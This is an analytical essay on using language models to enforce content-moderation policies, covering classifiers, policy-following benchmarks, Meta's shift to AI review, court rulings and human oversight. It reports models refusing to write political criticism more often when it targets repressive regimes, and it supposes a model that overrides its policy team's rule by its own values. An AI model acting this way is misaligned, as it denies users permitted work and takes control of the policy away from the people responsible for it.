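Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, which sells access to CoPE through a hosted service, although anyone can download the model. Zentropi's paper on the second version, *CoPE-B-A4B*, reports different figures for the first. On a test set with revised labels, the original CoPE's F1 is higher than before for sexual content (95 percent) and self-harm (91 percent), but lower for hate speech (81 percent), toxic speech (77 percent) and harassment (71 percent). Its recall on hate speech is almost the same as before, but its precision is 71 percent instead of 89. The model did not change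 between the two tests, so the differences must come from the posts, the policies or the labels that the company treated as correct.

Zentropi tells customers in the same document that a policy written for the first model may need different phrasing for the second. The second model did worse than the first on sexual content, and Zentropi says customers can fix this with a policy "well-matched to your golden dataset", meaning the examples whose labels they trust. This is sensible, but it reverses the usual order, because the customer treats the labels as correct and edits the policy until the model reproduces them. Whoever labeled those examples has then made value judgments that the written policy may only approximate.

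### A model that explains itself

OpenAI released a rival system, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of content and writes out its reasoning before it gives a conclusion, whereas CoPE gives only the label. OpenAI says that "the developer always decides what policy to use" and can revise it without retraining the model.

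OpenAI also used a different training method. It first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding the model for matching the correct judgments of human experts on policy-labeling tasks. If those experts routinely read something into a policy that wasn't there, the model would have learned to do the same. CoPE's developers tried to make such habits useless by giving the same post opposite labels, but this could work only to the extent that their own labels followed the policy text.

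OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model labeled each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every label was right. The larger version succeeded on 46.3 percent of texts, compared with 32.5 percent for the general model OpenAI built it from. This scoring is harsh, since a model that was right 90 percent of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷).

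OpenAI reports two limitations that are more relevant to the separation claim. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy. Either the labels contain guidance that is missing from the policy, or the model fails to extract all the guidance in the text. The model's written reasoning can also include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A policy team that checks the reasoning for stray values may therefore find some, but can't be sure that they affected the verdict.

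In Zentropi's comparison, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had an average F1 of 75 percent and the second CoPE model had 81 percent. But Zentropi chose the policies and produced the labels, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two would perform under someone else's rules.

### When the policy conflicts with the training

A better test uses policies that neither company wrote and that sometimes require an answer the model would not normally give. Researchers have built several such tests since early 2026, mostly for models that check images.

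*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 images and 28 policies. Other models first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed exposed body parts or a medical setting. A program then applied each policy's rules to those facts to produce the correct label. A photograph from a medical textbook might be allowed under a policy for medical education but forbidden under one for families. On the main score, a model receives credit only if it judges the same image correctly under both a policy that allows it and one that forbids it.

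| Model | Average share of policy pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained by the researchers | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point for PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6% |

A model that gives an image the same verdict under every policy scores zero, while one that flips a coin for each verdict gets about a quarter of the pairs right. The models at the bottom of the table apparently changed their verdicts too rarely or at the wrong times. Ordinary accuracy measures can hide this failure. One specialized model had an F1 of 59 percent but got only 3 percent of the pairs right, because it could recognize risky images without accounting for a policy that allowed them.

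The top row is more encouraging. Song and colleagues trained their model on matched pairs, with one policy permitting an image and another blocking it, and its score rose from 4.8 to 72.1 percent. On policies kept out of training, it scored 70.4 percent. Their method closely resembles CoPE's contradictory examples, though they are a separate team and worked with images instead of text. Much of the failure to follow a policy therefore seems to come from training, and developers can correct it.

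A model could still score low on this test because it misses visual details, such as a license plate, that some policies depend on. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) set up a sharper conflict in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They paired 62 harmful images with copies edited to remove the harmful part, and wrote five policies for all of them. The strictest policy forbids a picture of a kiss. The most permissive allows every image in the set, so a model can get full marks under it without recognizing anything in the images.

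Under the permissive policy, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly passed only 47 percent of the images. QwenGuard-7B, trained to enforce a particular safety policy, passed 16 percent. Llama Guard passed all of them, but it also caught no violations under three of the other four policies, so it was probably not following this one either. Piao and colleagues attribute such results to a mismatch between the policies and the models' "inherent safety priors".

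The results under the permissive policy support that explanation well. The researchers add that accuracy also falls sharply under the strictest policy, but several models did better under that policy than under the more moderate ones. GLM-4V-9B had its best F1 score, 73 percent, under the strictest policy. However, 59 percent of the images violated that policy, so a model that flagged everything would have scored about 74 percent (2 × 0.59 ÷ 1.59), and GLM-4V-9B's score isn't a sign that it was following the policy. GLM-4V-9B did flag everything under the permissive policy.

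Text classifiers behave similarly. Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard often labeled targeted insults and profanity safe, even though Bluesky's policy explicitly defines them as rude. Llama 4, a general model from the same company, labeled them as the policy required. Specialized safety training had apparently made Llama Guard less able to apply someone else's definition.

These leanings can come from the mixture of training examples. Qwen (2025), the AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a classifier more likely to pass borderline ones. The team used this effect to train stricter and looser models, then labeled as "controversial" any example the models classified differently. Customers can choose whether to treat controversial material as safe or unsafe. They can't rewrite the policy, but they know about this choice, whereas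 customers of a policy-steerable model may not know that its training mixture has made it stricter or looser.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tried to remove the influence of familiar ideas. They wrote policies at three levels of difficulty for 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. The first level has rules that a model can check one by one, and the second adds exceptions and conditions. The third rewrites the policy in terms of invented concepts, so a model has to learn the framework from the text. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0 percent of cases at the first level, 35.3 percent at the second and 12.9 percent at the third.

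The policies averaged about 21 rules each. If they were all that long and errors were independent, those results would correspond to roughly 97, 95 and 91 percent accuracy per rule. GPT-5.5 could thus apply most rules written in an unfamiliar vocabulary, though it made about three times as many mistakes per rule as it did with ordinary vocabulary. The drop may reflect the difficulty of keeping track of unfamiliar definitions more than any attachment to familiar values. These tests predate the strongest models now available, which may well do better.

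Wording can matter even when no values are in conflict. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that small changes in how a policy is phrased or presented can alter decisions about the same content. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that a model's design may come to determine how a policy is interpreted, and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argues that a prompt alone can't fully control a model's behavior. A team therefore can't establish that a model is following a policy just by giving it the policy. These problems don't rule out detached judgment, since human reviewers are inconsistent too.

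### Precedent without sympathy

People also find it hard to keep their sympathies out of a decision, and in at least one experiment a language model did this better than professional judges. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a precedent favored him. The choice of defendant strongly affected the judges' decisions and the precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics.

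Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). Unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's appeal to sympathy. Law students in an earlier version had behaved more like the model than like the judges. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked, and they described it as a formalist.

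This is the best evidence here that a model can be more detached than the people it might replace, but it comes from a single case with a single model, and the precedent gave the model something definite to follow. Five open models tested by He and colleagues usually preferred a rule's purpose to its narrow wording, which suggests that formalism is not a general trait of language models. The result also doesn't settle whether a formalist is desirable, because the judges may have been biased, or they may have been doing what the court did in *Riggs* when it refused to let a murderer inherit.

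A moderation system can also rely on precedent more directly. *Case as Judge* proposes storing past cases with their labels and classifying each new post by a vote among the labels of sufficiently similar cases. No language model reads the policy. This avoids sensitivity to wording, but somebody must decide how similar a case has to be to count. The baker's delighted post about locusts shares most of its words with an insult, so treating the two as alike would penalize the baker for praising something.

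### When a machine drafts the policy

So far, people have written the policy and the machine has adopted their point of view. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the policy as well. People supply only one sentence defining the subject. The system, Deep Policy Research, then searches the web for edge cases and definitions, turns what it finds into short rules, removes duplicates, and sorts the rules into sections. Then it looks for gaps and searches again.

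The researchers judged each policy by how well a second model could label content with it. Two small models had average F1 scores of 0.752 and 0.810 on a public collection of harmful text when given only the one-sentence definition, and 0.792 and 0.831 when given the machine-drafted policy. The scores were nearly as high with the definition alone, presumably because the models' training had already covered what people usually mean by hate or harassment.

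Wu and colleagues also tested advertisements against an advertising company's in-house policy, replacing one section at a time. The table gives F1 scores when the labeling model answered each question once.

| Section of the policy | One-sentence definition | Machine-drafted section | Section written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Financial claims | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |
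| Exploitative material | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Offensive material | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |

The system came close to the experts on exploitative material, where public guidance is plentiful, but did badly on financial claims, where the company has its own requirements about disclaimers. Searching could not reveal what the company had privately decided, so the system could only assume that the company's requirements were typical, just as a meat-eater can only assume that a vegetarian friend is typical if she has not explained her reasons.

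The way the system resolves conflicts is more troubling for the claim that enforcement can be separated from value judgment. When two candidate rules conflict, the system selects the one that more or better sources support. If most websites that discuss religious insults exempt jokes, the draft may exempt them too, although nobody at the company has considered the matter, and the enforcer then adopts a point of view that belongs to no one in particular.

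A policy team can fix this by reading the draft and changing what it dislikes, just as it can check a rewritten principle before adopting it. The draft may even raise cases the team had overlooked. But high accuracy would not show that the team had reviewed the draft. Wu and colleagues measure success by agreement with existing labels, and a company without such labels would have to decide what it wanted before it could tell whether the draft was right.

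### The case for an enforcer with values

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of how to design a model in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. This long document replaced the list of short principles that He and colleagues tested. In it, Anthropic generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and tries to explain the reasons for the rules it keeps.

Anthropic grants that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But rules don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

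The constitution also discusses a model that holds no values of its own and cares only about conforming to an outside authority. Such a model might refuse to help build a weapon because a document forbids it, without caring about the people the weapon would kill. Anthropic sees advantages in this design, since a model without values of its own has less reason to resist human control. Its main objection is that if the model stopped deferring, it would have no other ethical grounding.

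CoPE is close to the kind of system this argument warns against, but the danger is much smaller for a program that can output only a 0 or a 1. The constitution is about a general assistant that talks to people and acts for them, and Anthropic says that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. The constitution also keeps a few absolute prohibitions where a mistake would be so serious that predictability matters more than flexibility. A service that removes thousands of posts an hour could argue that predictability matters there too, but because its users need to know the rules.

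The objection has more force when the policy itself is bad, because a perfectly detached enforcer will serve anyone. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian governments could use a model like CoPE to suppress political speech, and they proposed licenses that forbid mass surveillance. They released the first CoPE under a license of that general type, but the second has the more permissive Apache license, and Zentropi only discourages using it for surveillance. A model with values might refuse to flag criticism of the police, but it could also overrule a legitimate policy team that wanted stricter rules on insults than its values supported.

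An enforcer could judge a rule without having the power to override it. Suppose a policy forbids all comparisons of believers to animals, and someone posts that the pilgrims sang like nightingales. A detached classifier removes the post. A model that leaves it up because the rule is foolish in this case has changed the policy. But a model could also remove the post and tell the policy team that it was a compliment, leaving the team to decide whether the rule should cover such posts.

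## Who is responsible for an automated judgment

When a model removes the nightingale post and reports that it was a compliment, the policy team still controls the rule only if someone on the team reads the report and can change the rule. The weakest form of the separation claim is that people keep authority over whatever value judgments enforcement contains, and it depends on arrangements like this.

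People have authority over a judgment only if they know the system makes it, can change it, and must answer for it to those it affects. A policy team that has never noticed that its classifier is lenient toward jokes can't decide whether to keep that leniency. A team that has noticed but can't get anyone to retrain the model has no control over it. And if the team never has to explain its choices, users whose posts are removed have no one to dispute the decision with.

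### How front-line decisions become policy

The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). They had too many cases, too little time and goals that were often vague, so they developed routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these habits and decisions "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If a welfare office makes applicants queue for so long that some give up, those people get no benefit, although no legislature voted to exclude them.

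Moderators work under similar pressure. A reviewer with a few seconds per post may learn to remove anything that mentions pilgrims and insects together. This bans such posts in practice, even if the written policy allows them, and the policy team may not know about it.

Replacing reviewers with a model could make their discretion easier to control. The managers Lipsky described could not watch every officer, but a company can record all of a model's decisions, run it again on old posts and correct it everywhere at once. But a quirk in the model affects every user, not just the people whose posts a particular reviewer sees. Much of the reviewers' discretion also passes to the engineers who choose the model's training examples and thresholds, so Lipsky's argument that workers with discretion in effect make policy then applies to those engineers.

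### Whether removal by AI expresses a human choice

American courts have begun to consider how closely an automated decision must follow a human one, because the First Amendment protects people's choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate posts, but sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional. Huddleston (2026) reads Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion as indicating that the First Amendment probably protects content moderation, but notes that the Justices disagreed about algorithms.

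In a separate opinion, quoted at length by Reason, Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared two ways of using software. In the first, people decide to remove posts that take a certain position and build an algorithm to find and delete them. Barrett thought the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. In the second, the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it only to remove whatever is "hateful". Barrett asked whether any human has made the expressive choice that the Constitution protects when a language model works out what that word covers.

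Barrett's first case satisfies the moderate separation claim, since people make the value judgment and the software carries it out. In the second, people supply little more than a thick term. Most real policies fall somewhere between the two. An instruction to remove comparisons of believers to vermin, with fifty decided examples, expresses a much more definite choice than the word "hateful", but it still leaves the case of the ducks to the model.

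EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* interprets the opinions of Barrett and three other Justices to mean that enforcement by opaque algorithms may receive less constitutional protection. In *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, the lawyer Corbin Barthold calls Barrett's opinion "wholly wrong" and argues that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI.

Later rulings have developed a different part of *Moody*, a footnote in which the majority left open whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that respond only to users' behavior, without any standards for content. Zhao's *TikTok After Moody* describes how trial judges in several states relied on this footnote when they refused to dismiss lawsuits over the recommendation feeds of TikTok and Meta. One New York judge accepted, at that early stage, that the choices at issue might be the user's and not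 the company's. According to AEI, a think tank, a federal judge in California distinguished such feeds from a platform's enforcement of its policies on hate speech and other banned content. These cases don't answer Barrett's question about an AI that removes posts.

A company that claims its algorithm's choices as its own may be held liable for them. A federal law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but not for their own speech. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, explains that an appeals court used *Moody* against TikTok in 2024, reasoning that if arranging other people's videos is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's speech under Section 230. Calvert thinks this is a mistake, because the right to select a user's video does not turn the video into the company's speech.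 The dispute is about promoting posts, but it shows why a company might want to call a decision its own when it invokes the First Amendment and attribute it to users when it invokes Section 230.

### Weighing rights during enforcement

Article 14(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires services to be diligent, objective and proportionate in "applying and enforcing" their rules, with due regard to the rights of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression. A service must therefore consider users' rights when it enforces a policy, even if the policy itself is good.

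This goes against the strict separation claim. If a rule forbids all comparisons of believers to animals, removing the nightingale post applies it correctly, but the service must also consider whether the removal is proportionate. Judging proportionality is evaluative because it means weighing what a restriction achieves against how much it burdens the person restricted. The Oversight Board's *Reasonable, proportionate and effective* (2025) recommends a similar human rights test for another duty in the same law, the duty to reduce the broader risks that large platforms create.

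A company can reply that it meets the duty through general arrangements, such as exceptions, thresholds and appeals, because nobody could weigh free expression separately for each of a million posts. If so, the rule-writers can still do most of the weighing in advance. But a service cannot fully automate the rest, because Article 20 of the Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints and forbids making those decisions solely by automated means.

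### Meta replaces reviewers

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still write the policies, evaluate the AI and handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. The company said that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" but helps it apply that judgment more consistently. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds, "The only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies."

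That would not have reassured Lipsky, but the examples in Meta's announcement do suit automation, such as stolen passwords, impersonated celebrities, a fake sporting goods shop and sexual solicitation. People who disagree about politics can agree on whether an account belongs to a celebrity, because that is a question of fact. Neither document gives results for hate speech or harassment, where the claim that enforcement can be separated from value judgment is weaker.

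Wallace (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that by June language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta aimed to automate at least 90 percent of the work for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

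Switching models can change what users may say even when no rule changes. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models given the same long policy often disagreed about difficult cases. If Gemini and Muse Spark disagree about the duck post, replacing one with the other changes the policy Meta enforces. Meta can find such changes by running both models on the same posts and giving the policy team the posts where the models disagree.

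In November, several unnamed Meta employees complained to the *Guardian*. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that some moderation teams had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), employees also said that the AI often removed posts it should have left up and had particular trouble with languages other than English. One employee had repeatedly tried to raise a problem with a team before learning that it no longer existed.

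Employees are well placed to know whether anyone is left with the authority to correct the AI's mistakes, but a few anonymous accounts can't establish how often it makes them. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also reports that some staff thought opaque systems could hide who was behind a disputed decision. Meta denied any political bias and pointed out that users can appeal.

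### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta also replied that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. It had given the *Financial Times* the same figures in June, so they may be little evidence of how the systems performed as Meta expanded their use.

Nobody can count mistakes without first deciding which answers are correct. Meta says it compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deploying the system, but it doesn't say whether it calculated the 13 percent figure this way. If it did, a mistake is a decision those reviewers disagreed with.

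A small change in the reference labels can remove an advantage of this size. Suppose Meta tests ordinary reviewers and an AI on 1,000 posts. They give the same verdict on 893 posts, and the reference labels count 40 of those shared verdicts as wrong. On the other 107 posts, exactly one side must be right. If the labels favor the AI on 60 and the reviewers on 47, the totals are

reviewers: 40 + 60 = 100 mistakes,

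AI: 40 + 47 = 87 mistakes.

The AI has made 13 percent fewer mistakes. A second panel of experts, equally careful but a little more tolerant of mockery, might reverse the label on seven of the 60 posts. The reviewers would then have 93 mistakes and the AI 94, although neither had changed a verdict.

The risk is greater if the training labels came from the same sort of people. According to heise, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. A model that reproduces those reviewers' habits will score well against labels that contain the same habits, even where the policy team would disagree with them. The test is still useful for cases such as a stolen password, where almost any competent panel would give the same answer and an AI that scores better is in fact better at judging them.

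An average can also hide worse results for some users. Suppose reviewers and the AI each judge equal numbers of English and Burmese posts. The reviewers make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in Burmese, while the AI makes 720 and 150. The AI's total of 870 is 13 percent lower, but it makes 50 percent more mistakes in Burmese. Meta's figure and its employees' complaints about other languages could therefore both be true. To check, outsiders would need the results for each language and each policy.

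### Getting an explanation

An account suspension in October suggests how hard it can be to learn why an automated system acted. Wallace reports that Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta vice president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, the same executive said that security software had detected an AI tool reading profiles in intense bursts and had wrongly taken the account down. The software was not a content classifier, but Meta evidently could not reliably explain its action on the day.

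In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of favoring his opponent. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally and threatened it with a fine of 500,000 reais a day. Meta denied treating the candidates differently and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors told the court that the company had still not fully complied with its orders, including one to explain how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. As of early November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

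The case did produce some human oversight. Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Few users have a court to demand this for them. A two-hour limit would also have been too long to help No Kings, whose account was restored in 90 minutes.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded soon after the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrong removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material, but worried about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms". They asked Meta to audit the models regularly and publish its test results.

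On October 1, the Oversight Board invited public comments for a report that would advise the whole industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks how language models compare with existing systems, when to send cases to people, how appeals should work and how to test the models. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it may be able to examine claims that outsiders can't. It had apparently not published the report by early December.

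Comments can supply knowledge that a policy team lacks. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, described a video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice box emoji stood for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A company has to learn about codes like this from somebody, whether people or machines enforce its policy.

The Oversight Board's earlier research gives another reason to examine the models. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) covers models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026), the models refused to write political criticism more than twice as often when it concerned repressive regimes. This doesn't show that the models moderate unfairly, because refusing to write criticism is different from removing somebody else's. But companies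 that use them could acquire a political leaning that nobody there chose.

### What appeals can correct

An appeal gives one user a second decision, but whether it gives people authority over the system depends on whether the result affects later decisions. Users won 210 appeals over the cartoon of the Colombian police, yet the image stayed in Meta's bank. Training a model on the results of appeals lets people's reversals influence later decisions, but if the AI decides most appeals, its next version will learn partly from its own judgments.

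Meta's ordinary review also misses errors that the company can recognize on a closer look. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes "summary" decisions, which cover cases where Meta reversed its decision after the Board selected them. One from 2026 concerns an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva. These reversals show that outside attention can change Meta's decisions, but not how often ordinary review fails, because the Board chooses unusual cases.

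The Board has less power over the system than over individual posts. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on posts but only has to respond to its policy recommendations. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, including any it declined to follow.

Users may not feel that appeals give them much control. In a 2020 experiment, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several ways of appealing moderation decisions. None made participants consider the process fairer or more accountable than having no appeal. Some participants used their appeals to object to automation or to the purpose of moderation, which a person reviewing a single post can do little to change.

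Appeals also reveal few missed violations. A pilgrim who never sees the locust post can't report it, even if it encourages her neighbors to despise her. Counting appeals would therefore lead a policy team to overestimate wrong removals relative to missed violations.

### Publishing the weights

If a company published its thresholds, users could see how it weighs wrongful removals against missed violations. Companies have a fair reason to keep thresholds secret, because a spammer who knows that the system acts on scores above 0.9 can reword a message until it scores 0.89. A threshold also means little without the model, since 0.9 from Gemini may not represent the same risk as 0.9 from Muse Spark.

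A company could instead publish the ratio between the harms of the two errors, which would help spammers much less and would still apply if the model changed. It would also have to publish error rates for each subject and language, so people could check whether the system matched the stated priorities. The Digital Services Act already requires services to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rates, but not this ratio.

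There is little direct evidence on whether publishing these settings would work, because services often keep them secret. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would tolerate more missed violations, it gave no ratio, but critics and supporters could still argue about the choice. Publication makes such arguments possible but does not give users any power over the outcome.

### Keeping people in the process

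Human review is the most common proposal for keeping authority over an automated system, but it is often a weak one. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make a faulty system look legitimate. A moderator who sees the system's decision and has ten seconds to approve it is in a poor position to disagree.

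Which cases reviewers see matters as much as how much time they have. Under Meta's plan, people will handle the most complex and serious decisions, but a person or system must first identify them. If reviewers receive only the posts with uncertain scores, they never see the mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Muhumuza and colleagues' classifier gave some of its wrong labels an average probability of 0.71, so a service that sent reviewers only posts scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 would have missed many of those errors.

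Random checks avoid this problem and need few reviewers. If they examine 1,000 randomly chosen removals and judge 10 percent of them wrong, the rate for all removals is probably within about two percentage points of that, whether the service made ten thousand or ten million. The estimate is much less precise for small groups. If only 20 of the 1,000 posts are in Burmese, the margin of error for Burmese is about 13 points, so the company has to sample that language separately. It must also sample posts that stayed up.

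These checks still depend on reference labels, so the policy team should decide some of the sampled cases itself, without seeing the model's verdict. That would show where the model's values differ from the team's. The team could then also test whether it controls the system. If it rules that the duck post may stay up, it can have the engineers change the system and check a month later whether the system still removes similar posts.
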